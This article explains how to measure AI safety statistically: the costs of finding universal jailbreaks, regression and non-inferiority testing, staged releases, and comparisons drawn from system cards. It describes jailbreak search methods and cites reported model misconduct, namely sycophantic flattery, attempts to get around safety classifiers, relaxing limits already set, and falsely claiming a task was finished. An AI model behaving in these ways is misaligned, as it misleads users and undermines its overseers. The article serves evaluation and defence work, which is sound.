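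Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that in early data, Fable 5 handled at least 95% of sessions entirely by itself. Unlike an ordinary session, a safety test consists of the requests that the classifiers are meant to catch. Vals AI found that nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions led to refusals, so a test in those areas largely measures the classifiers.

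The complete system is the right thing to test for finding out what a member of the public could get from it. Results for Fable 5 are a poor guide to what Mythos 5 users could get, because those users have fewer safeguards. Results for a complete system can also go out of date without any change to the model, because the company can adjust the classifiers at any time.

### What an attacker has to spend

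Computer security specialists often measure a system's strength by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. If an attack breaks one model on the first try and another only on the tenth, a test that allows ten tries gives a success rate of 100% for both, even though the second model takes about ten times as much effort to break.

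FAR.AI's leaderboard measures this cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), the technical report behind it, defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The report covers five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on new requests, so the cost of finding the first one matters more than the success rate of an average attack.

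The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72.

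| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The share of attacks that were universal depended heavily on how they were chosen. For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. The order of the models stayed the same.

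The average cost is the total amount spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100. The estimate also accounts for many successful attacks being near-copies of one another. It comes to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the four domains where universal jailbreaks turned up. Skipping the eight-request check would make the attack far more expensive. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain, the cost would rise from $581 to about $6,200.

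Changing how the cost is calculated can also change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber, the model's cheapest domain. By the other calculation, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains, at $206. These dollar figures are useful for comparing models, but they aren't market prices for a jailbreak, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

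A model can also be cheap to jailbreak without having weak safeguards. If a company halves the price of using its model, each jailbreak attempt costs half as much, even though the model's defences haven't changed. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this by counting calculations instead of dollars, but then the size of the model affects the result. In their tests on the Qwen2.5 models from 2024, the guided search needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on the largest model as on the smallest. The largest model is about 15 times the size, so each step of the attack takes roughly 15 times as much computing. Most of the increase therefore came from running a bigger model rather than from stronger resistance.

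### What finding no jailbreak proves

Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks means, by the rule of three, that at most about 0.3% of all combinations are universal, with 95% confidence. Since there are more than 100 million combinations, about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist, and most attackers would need to find only one.

The leaderboard's minimum cost of about $14,200 comes from the same rule. When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, Timm and colleagues calculate the cost as if it had found about three. If they tested ten times as many random attacks and still found none, the minimum would rise to about $142,000 without any change in the safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have the $14,200 minimum, so it can't show which of them is stronger. All four models have the same minimum in biology, where the search found no universal jailbreaks.

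The automated judge may also have missed some attacks that met the 75% threshold. People checked 600 answers and found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%. The miss rate is based entirely on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample also included 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none of those counted as harmful after a second review, so the judge's miss rate on OpenAI and Anthropic models is unknown.

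The test's most important omission is adaptive attacks, which use the model's answers to improve the next attempt. Timm and colleagues excluded these because of the cost, but note that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Anthropic has also reported finding no universal jailbreaks in its own testing of Fable 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. This is further evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but a company's own tests can miss the same attacks outsiders miss.

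### When a ranking can be right although the rates are wrong

A judge's errors do not change the order of models if its error rates are the same for every model and it flags a larger share of harmful answers than of safe ones. The measured attack success rates may all be wrong, but a model with a higher true rate will still have a higher measured rate, provided that the test is large enough to keep chance from changing the order.

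Even when the judge's error rates differ between models, a ranking is safe if the gap is too large for those errors to explain. The highest false positive rate Timm and colleagues found for any model was 4.6%. At that rate, an attack that never worked would seem to succeed on about 3 of the 72 requests in a domain, far below the 54 needed to count as universal. False positives therefore can't explain the hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Missed jailbreaks probably can't explain the gap either. The judge missed about a quarter of the harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, but still found many jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. To account for the gap, it would have to be much worse at spotting harmful answers from the other two models.

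Timm and colleagues also varied the settings of their cost calculation, including the threshold for a universal jailbreak and the number of requests in the first check. The dollar amounts changed considerably, but Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost far more. Random and expert attacks also gave very similar results for which combinations of model and domain were weakest. This is good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had stronger defences against fixed attacks in July 2026. The evidence is much weaker for adaptive attacks, since Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a different type of attack can reverse the order of two models.

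The ranking was possible because universal jailbreaks were common on two of the models. Among 1,000 random attacks, 63 successes on one model and none on another is a clear difference. If one combination in 10,000 were universal for Claude Fable 5 and one in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 would have ten times as many universal jailbreaks, but there would be a 90% chance that none of the same 1,000 attacks was universal for either model.

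## How much testing it takes to show that a new version is worse

When a developer replaces a model, the new version may fail more often than the old one, and showing this can take a very large test. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, the number of tests needed for each version is about

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 tests per version, while detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million. With that many tests, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two versions are equally safe.

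### Where the formula comes from

Suppose two versions of a model have true failure rates p₁ and p₂, and each is tested n times. When failures are rare, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of about √((p₁ + p₂) ÷ n). The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because the measured difference varies by chance around the true one, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in total, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Solving for n gives about 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² tests of each version, where 7.84 is 2.8 squared.

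The number of failures a developer has to collect depends on how much worse the new version is, but not on how rare the failures are:

| Increase in failure rate | Failures from the old version | Failures from the new version | Tests per version if the old rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 1,810 | 165 million |
| 50% | 78 | 118 | 7.8 million |
| Doubling | 24 | 47 | 2.4 million |
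| Fivefold | 3 | 15 | 290,000 |

Detecting a doubling therefore takes about 70 failures in all, whether they occur among a few thousand answers or a few million. The last row is a rough guide because the formula assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few failures. Exact tests are safer in that case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows error bars based on the same assumption shrinking to zero width on a mathematics test with 15 questions.

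Public safety tests are too small for most comparisons. Kaur calculated that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. For HarmBench, with 400 prompts, the chance is 18.7%. An 80% chance would require 3,679 prompts per version, or 4,670 if the statistical test looks for changes in either direction. A safety test that is large enough to expose a 1% failure rate can therefore be too small to show that the next version fails half as often.

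In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. They then checked how often it still wrote the insecure version. Two thousand answers from each model typically contained no failures, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. Settling the question took a few hundred thousand answers in total. Their method, which combines extrapolation with importance sampling, needs only about 1,000 labelled answers. Its estimates were within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, which is accurate enough to show a hundredfold change but not a doubling.

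### When a difference isn't significant

Suppose the old version fails twice in 1,000 tests and the new one fails five times in 1,000. If the versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear about 45% of the time (p ≈ 0.45), so the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the new version's failure rate runs from about 0.4 to 26 times the old rate, so a developer could report that testing found no significant loss of safety even if the new version were much less safe. If the measured rates were exactly right, the new version would fail two and a half times as often, and showing that would take about 6,100 tests per version.

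*Phantom Gains* (2026), which studied models trained on their own output, shows how a small test can also suggest harm that may not exist. In a test of ten harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by ten percentage points during training. A larger test sent 50 requests four times each, but even this test could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about whether the training reduced safety. It adds that a better test would need more requests, not more answers to the same ones.

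In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), four of nine new models scored worse than their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The paper treats only the two largest of these changes, 14.9 and 22.8 percentage points, as established, because their confidence intervals exclude zero. The results don't show whether the other two models became less safe.

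### Non-inferiority tests

A rule that blocks a release only when tests show a statistically significant worsening gives developers an incentive to test less, since a smaller test is less likely to detect one. Non-inferiority testing instead requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse. The developer first sets a margin, which is the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate, and release the new version only if the whole interval lies below the margin. If the old version fails twice in 1,000 tests and the new version fails five times in 1,000, the interval extends to nearly one percentage point. A developer with a margin of half a percentage point would have to keep the old version or test more.

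The method is common in medicine, where a cheaper or gentler treatment may be worth using if it works almost as well. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of the antibiotic amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers had set a margin of eight percentage points. They measured a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so they accepted the reduced treatment as non-inferior.

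*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules. In one example, the new model's true score is 20 points lower, the margin is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm releases this model 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. The paper also reports a simulation with 32 categories of use, in which the new model was slightly worse than the margin allowed in one category. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%.

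If the two versions really are equally safe, with failure rate p, the number of tests per version needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

n ≈ 7.84 × 2p ÷ margin²

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ruling out an increase of another one in 100,000 takes about 1.6 million tests per version. Halving that margin raises the number to 6.3 million. A developer can always make the test easier to pass by choosing a wider margin, so the margin needs as much scrutiny as the result. If the old version fails once in 10,000 requests, even a margin of one percentage point would allow the new one to fail about 100 times as often.

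The main drawback is that good updates also fail when the test is too small. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on recognising digits, the procedure kept the old model in every run, even in a set of runs where the new one was more accurate on average. Keeping the old version can also be risky, because if it has a serious flaw that the new version fixes, users stay exposed to that flaw during a long wait for proof.

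### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Developers usually send the same prompts to both versions, which allows them to compare the results prompt by prompt. Suppose each version fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts, and eight of each version's failures are on prompts that the other handles safely:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 982 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 2 |

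Both versions have a failure rate of 1%, so comparing the totals shows no change. Yet the new version fixes eight failures and introduces eight others. If the old failures were crude jokes and the new ones are dangerous advice about medicines, the update has made the model worse.

The standard test for paired results is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally safe overall, each remaining prompt is equally likely to be newly broken or newly fixed, like a coin toss. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the test that looks only for worsening. Five newly broken prompts and none newly fixed would be significant, because the probability of five heads in a row is about 3%. The table's eight newly broken and eight newly fixed prompts are the even split expected from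 equally safe versions. The test can't detect that one kind of failure has replaced another, so someone has to read the newly broken cases.

Pairing can also reduce the number of prompts needed. The formula becomes

n ≈ 7.84 × d ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of prompts on which the two versions get different results. Take the doubling from 1% to 2% again. If the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed on, plus as many others, d is 1% and about 800 prompts are enough. If the two versions never fail on the same prompt, d is 3% and pairing saves nothing.

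On ordinary benchmarks, models mostly get the same questions right, so pairing, or testing both versions on the same questions, greatly reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut that number by a factor of 2.15. For rare failures, the reduction depends on why they are rare. If a few prompts always cause failures, both versions will probably fail on many of the same ones, and pairing helps. If both versions fail one time in 100 on every prompt, they will fail together on only about one prompt in 10,000, and pairing hardly helps.

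Random variation can also make the new version seem to fail on a prompt that the old one handled safely. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong, even though the temperature was zero. Different hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. In safety tests, Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common result over 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. Testers can resend each prompt that seems to have regressed to both versions, perhaps 100 times each. If the new version gives 30 harmful answers and the old one none, the regression on that prompt is real, even if the total number of failures across all prompts did not rise.

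A new version can be safer overall but still fail in some cases where the old one didn't. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested how easily attackers could compromise coding agents, running each setup four times. Attackers compromised only the older Qwen3.5-27B on 310 setups and only the newer Qwen3.8-27B on five. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, the counts were 227 and seven. Both updates were big improvements against these attacks, but a developer would still want to examine the new failures.

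A new version may be most likely to have new weaknesses when the developer builds it from scratch. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models. They varied pretraining, in which a model learns language from a large body of text, and post-training, in which it learns to refuse harmful requests. When they changed only the random order of examples in post-training, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs. When they also repeated pretraining on the same data with a different random seed, the share fell to 27%. Two versions can therefore have different weak points even if their training data and safety training are the same.

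### Twenty categories, twenty chances of a false alarm

Safety reports usually give separate results for each category of harm. If a developer tests 20 categories at the 5% level and the new version is no worse in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

assuming the categories are independent. An isolated regression in one category may therefore mean nothing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the company described two of the model's apparent regressions as having low statistical significance.

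The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of categories, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it nearly doubles the number of prompts needed. Each version would then need about 4,500 prompts per category, or 90,000 in total, to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

A developer can also combine the categories, and Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of doing so. Pooling all the prompts works best when the model has become slightly worse at everything. Testing only the category with the biggest standardised drop works best when only one category has become worse. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values from all the categories, is a compromise between the two. The choice matters for safety because pooling can hide a serious regression in one small category.

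Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if the new version must pass in every category. A version that is too dangerous in one category would have to pass that category's test, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so, however many other categories there are. But this requirement also makes it hard for a safe version to pass. If a safe version has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising its chance of passing all 20 to 80% would take a little over twice as many prompts per category.

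Testing many candidate versions requires a correction for their number, because one of them may pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who tests 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same data and releases any that pass. The developer released a harmful model 97.5% of the time without the correction and 3% of the time with it.

### Watching a staged release

In a staged release, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Real traffic provides far more data than any test set. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, 1% of consumer traffic is about 26 million messages a day. Detecting an increase from one failure per million messages to two takes about 24 million messages per version, so one day would be enough if the company could recognise every failure.

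In practice, the amount of testing needed depends on how accurate the judge is. Suppose it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers. If people check everything it flags, the trial still takes about a day, but they have to read about 26,000 flagged answers from each version. If the company only compares the number of flags, it would need about 19 billion messages per version, or two years of the trial, because false flags far outnumber real ones. Even in the one-day trial, the new version would give real people about 50 harmful answers before the company could expect to notice the doubling. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude, but not if they help with weapons. In the two-year trial, the new version would give about 38,000 harmful answers.

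Companies also want to check the results as they arrive and stop early if the new version is clearly worse. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated updates that a developer should approve only if unintended changes affect less than 2% of cases. When the true rate was exactly 2% and the developer recalculated an ordinary 95% bound after every five samples, the developer eventually approved 33% of the updates. With a test designed for repeated checking, the developer approved 3.3%.

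A tester can treat the evidence as a series of bets, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. The tester starts with one imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the new version is no worse. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the total after every result and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches $20.

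For example, each time the two versions get different results, the tester could bet half the money that the new one failed. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. Eight newly broken prompts in a row would turn $1 into about $26 and raise the alarm. An ordinary test planned in advance could reach significance with five, so the freedom to stop at any time requires more evidence.

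Zhou and colleagues use several of these tests together to decide whether a new version is better, worse or about the same. They found that a judge's confident mistakes cause particular trouble for a common method, which sends people mainly the answers that the judge is unsure about. A single human label correcting such a mistake can change the estimate so much that the tester has to keep every bet small. As the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, this method needed more human labels. It is better to keep checking some of the answers that the judge is sure about.

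Another way to save labels is to have people check only the cases where the two versions disagree. With this approach, *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) typically needed 327 labels instead of 2,906. Its guarantees cover models that choose from fixed answers, such as "spam" or "not spam", but not open-ended answers scored by a judge. Two chatbot replies are almost never identical, so nearly every pair would count as a disagreement.

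### Tests for any change in behaviour

Companies that build products on someone else's model often don't know when it has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) traces work on this problem back to at least 2021, when researchers documented shifts in commercial machine learning services. Early studies mostly compared scores on fixed tasks before and after an update, while newer tests compare the whole distribution of a model's behaviour.

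*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the old and new models and scores every answer for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns to tell the two sets of scores apart and is then tested on the next batch. If it keeps telling them apart, the behaviour has changed. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't raise an alarm.

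Researchers tried the test on three open models after deliberately undoing their safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts, it detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, fewer than 5% of the tests raised a false alarm.

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but not that it has become worse; one of the changes the test detected was an improvement in translation. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Rare failures raise the same difficulty. If the rate of harmful answers rises from one in 100,000 to ten in 100,000, a test of 2,000 prompts will most likely contain no harmful answers from either version. The test could still catch the change indirectly if the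 update also altered ordinary answers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the even simpler question of whether the model behind a service has changed at all. Detecting a change is a good reason to rerun safety tests, but it doesn't show what the results will be.

### Why regression suites wear out

A regression suite reruns past failures on each new version, and it becomes less informative as developers fix those failures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial safeguard that can adapt to a new kind of attack within 16 to 24 hours. Once staff confirm the attack, the system generates about 4,000 training examples modelled on it and retrains the safeguard. Later versions should then do well on that attack, but this is little evidence of how they will handle attacks that nobody has reported yet. According to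 the paper, most public test sets don't grow as new jailbreaks appear, so a safeguard can score well on them and still miss recent threats.

As developers fix more cases, scores approach 100% and stop changing. Suppose a test suite has 500 old jailbreaks, and each now works one time in 10,000. If they all worked ten times as often on a new version, that version would still have about a 61% chance of passing every case in one run. This is why OpenAI replaced its older safety tests with harder ones.

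Choosing cases because a model failed on them can also make the next version look safer than it is. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, and the same model might handle the prompts well on a second try. Suppose testers collect 500 prompts that each drew one harmful answer, but the old version fails on each only one time in 50. Rerunning the old version would produce about ten failures instead of 500, so a new version that also fails ten times is no better. For a fair comparison, testers have to run both versions on the finished suite, and do so again whenever they add cases, because the expanded suite measures something different. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) restarts its count of the evidence each time a benchmark grows.

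The biggest gap in a test suite is the failures that were never added to it. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find attacks on successive generations of Google's open Gemma models. Attacks found on one generation produced harmful answers from another only 1.4 to 7.9% of the time. But new searches succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2. A developer who only reran the old attacks could have concluded that Gemma 3 was much safer.

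Old attacks sometimes keep working for longer. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of their prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another from a new pretraining run, where they worked only about 7% less often. Much of the difference may be because these prompts were mostly general jailbreaks from public collections, while the Gemma attacks came from a search against one particular model. If so, a suite of widely known jailbreaks should stay useful longer than one built from attacks a red team found on a single version.

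Regression suites are also good at catching the return of known failures, which is what they were designed to do. Retraining can undo an earlier fix, and the effect is often large. If an update brings back an old jailbreak that works half the time, and the suite contains ten versions of it, a single run has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one success, assuming the versions succeed independently. *Alteron* (2026) reused one fixed test set on four versions of a text classifier and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. The suite also takes few enough resources to run after changes that don't touch the model itself. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends running it whenever a company changes its prompt templates or makes major updates to the documents the model consults.

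Known failures also deserve attention because attackers know about them. Someone who wants to misuse a new model can start with the jailbreaks that worked on the last one, many of which are already public. If one of these works on the new version, attackers can use it from the day of release, whereas an undiscovered weakness does no harm until someone finds it.

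## What published comparisons between model versions show

Developers usually publish a system card, or safety report, with each new model, and many cards compare the new version with earlier ones. Usually some failures become more common in the new version and others less common, and some of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Developers often release the new version despite a known regression.

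### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had generally looked good in offline tests, which use prepared conversations. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else, users with the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

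Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try updates early and give feedback. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the quantitative results were good.

The flattery was too common to count as a rare failure. Users noticed it within days, and a modest test would have found it if one had existed. The A/B test was little help because people often like being flattered. A rare failure is even harder to catch with an A/B test, since most users in the trial never see it.

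### GPT-5.3 Instant

In March 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-5.3 Instant with the two versions before it. On OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, the new model scored better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant but worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. It did worse than both on sexual content and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. Its scores for graphic violence and violent wrongdoing also fell, but those two declines had low statistical significance. In the other categories, it matched or beat earlier models.

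The self-harm regression appeared in two kinds of test. One uses fixed conversations and grades only the model's last answer. In the other, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and OpenAI grades every answer. A regression that appears in both is less likely to be a quirk of one set of prompts.

OpenAI also tested the model with real users and saw no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. It released the model, promising to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed. It relied on safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate for the model's weakness on sexual content.

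The same card shows how an average can hide a large change. On one version of HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, the overall score fell only from 95.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 95.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The new model was 4.4 percentage points better at asking for important missing information and 4.0 points better at expressing doubt when nobody could be certain. But it was 10.1 points worse at asking about the user's situation before referring them elsewhere.

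### Why offline and online results can disagree

OpenAI had met the same problem four months earlier with GPT-5.1, which came in a fast version, Instant, and a slower one, Thinking. OpenAI compared each with the latest GPT-5 model of the same kind:

| Type of conversation | Model | Offline result | Early online result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Slightly better, low confidence |
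| Mental health | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Better | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Instant | Slightly worse | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Slightly worse | Better, high confidence |

The last row is the clearest disagreement, because OpenAI had high confidence in the online improvement.

Both results can be correct, because they measure different things. OpenAI's offline tests focus on conversations close to the worst case, while an online test measures how often the model fails across the conversations people actually have. Suppose that one in 100 conversations about distress is as hard as those in the offline test:

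| Conversations | Share of the total | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 14% |
| All | 100% | 0.20% | 0.19% |

Failures would rise by 40% in the offline test but fall by about 5% in the online test. The version with the lower overall rate might still be less safe, since the people in the hard conversations may be the ones at greatest risk.

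The offline conversations are also typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. They therefore test whether the new model can recover from another model's mistakes. If the new model rarely makes those mistakes itself, it will rarely have to recover from them in real use.

Users can also change their behaviour in response to a new version. If a warmer model leads more people to confide in it, failures related to emotional reliance could become more common even if the model handles each message as before. An online test can detect this, but testing on a fixed set of conversations or replaying old ones through the new version can't.

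Safeguards may also hide a regression in an online trial, because they are active there but not in the main offline tests. If a classifier blocks the extra harmful answers, the online failure rate stays the same even though the model has become worse.

Finally, the online result may be noise, because a small trial contains few of these failures. OpenAI gives neither the number of failures nor a margin of error for its online test of GPT-5.3 Instant, so seeing no increase in self-harm failures is weak evidence that there wasn't one. The two offline tests are better evidence that the model itself got worse, though they don't show how many users this affected.

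### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic publishes margins of error for many of its comparisons, which makes them easier to assess. One test sends the model single harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. Anthropic runs it both without a system prompt and with the one used on claude.ai, its consumer site, but leaves out the other safeguards that protect the finished products. The table gives the share of answers that the judge considered helpful to the harmful request. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and the rest from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards:

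| Model | Harmful answers without a system prompt | Harmful answers with the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% (± 0.13) | 1.21% (± 0.09) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |

Without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave 44% more harmful answers than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 gave 74% more than Fable 5. Both increases are much larger than the margins of error. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

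Many of the additional failures were probably mild. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the request and then offer related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly and counts such answers as failures.

In longer conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was about as safe as Mythos 5 overall, but it did worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic reports that the claude.ai system prompt and the safeguards in its products reduced these problems.

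Anthropic's automated behavioural audit ranked the models differently. In this audit, one AI model puts the tested model through simulated situations and another scores its conduct over the whole task. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 had the best results of any Claude model up to July 2026 and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Yet it handled single harmful requests worse than Opus 4.8 did, so a model's audit results can improve while its answers to single requests get worse.

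Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, the model it directly replaces, on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, but slightly worse than Opus 5, which Anthropic had released less than six weeks earlier. Whether it is a regression therefore depends on which model it is compared with. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and more readily believed users who claimed permission they couldn't prove. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

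Some published differences are too uncertain to interpret. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Mythos 5 behaved appropriately in 54% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 60%, each with a margin of error of 14 points. If those are 95% margins, the true change could be from about 14 points worse to 26 points better.

For the rarest failures, the cards give only an upper limit. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and found that both models tried to get around safety classifiers or other restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Rates of one in 11,000 and one in ten million would both fall under that limit, so the figure shows that the behaviour is rare but not whether it is becoming more or less common.

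### When the test changes as well as the model

When a developer improves its tests, new results become harder to compare with old ones. In one test, Anthropic gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests ten times each. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the time, but in September it reported 83.6% for the same model. Mythos 5.1 scored 90.3%, 6.7 points better than Opus 5's September score but only 1.3 points better than its July one.

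Fable 5's share of harmful answers with the claude.ai prompt changed even more in relative terms, from 1.49% in the July card to 0.46% in the September one. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates to its evaluations. The September card shows no improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which scored 0.47%. Comparing that result with Fable 5's July figure would wrongly suggest that the new version had cut harmful answers by more than two thirds.

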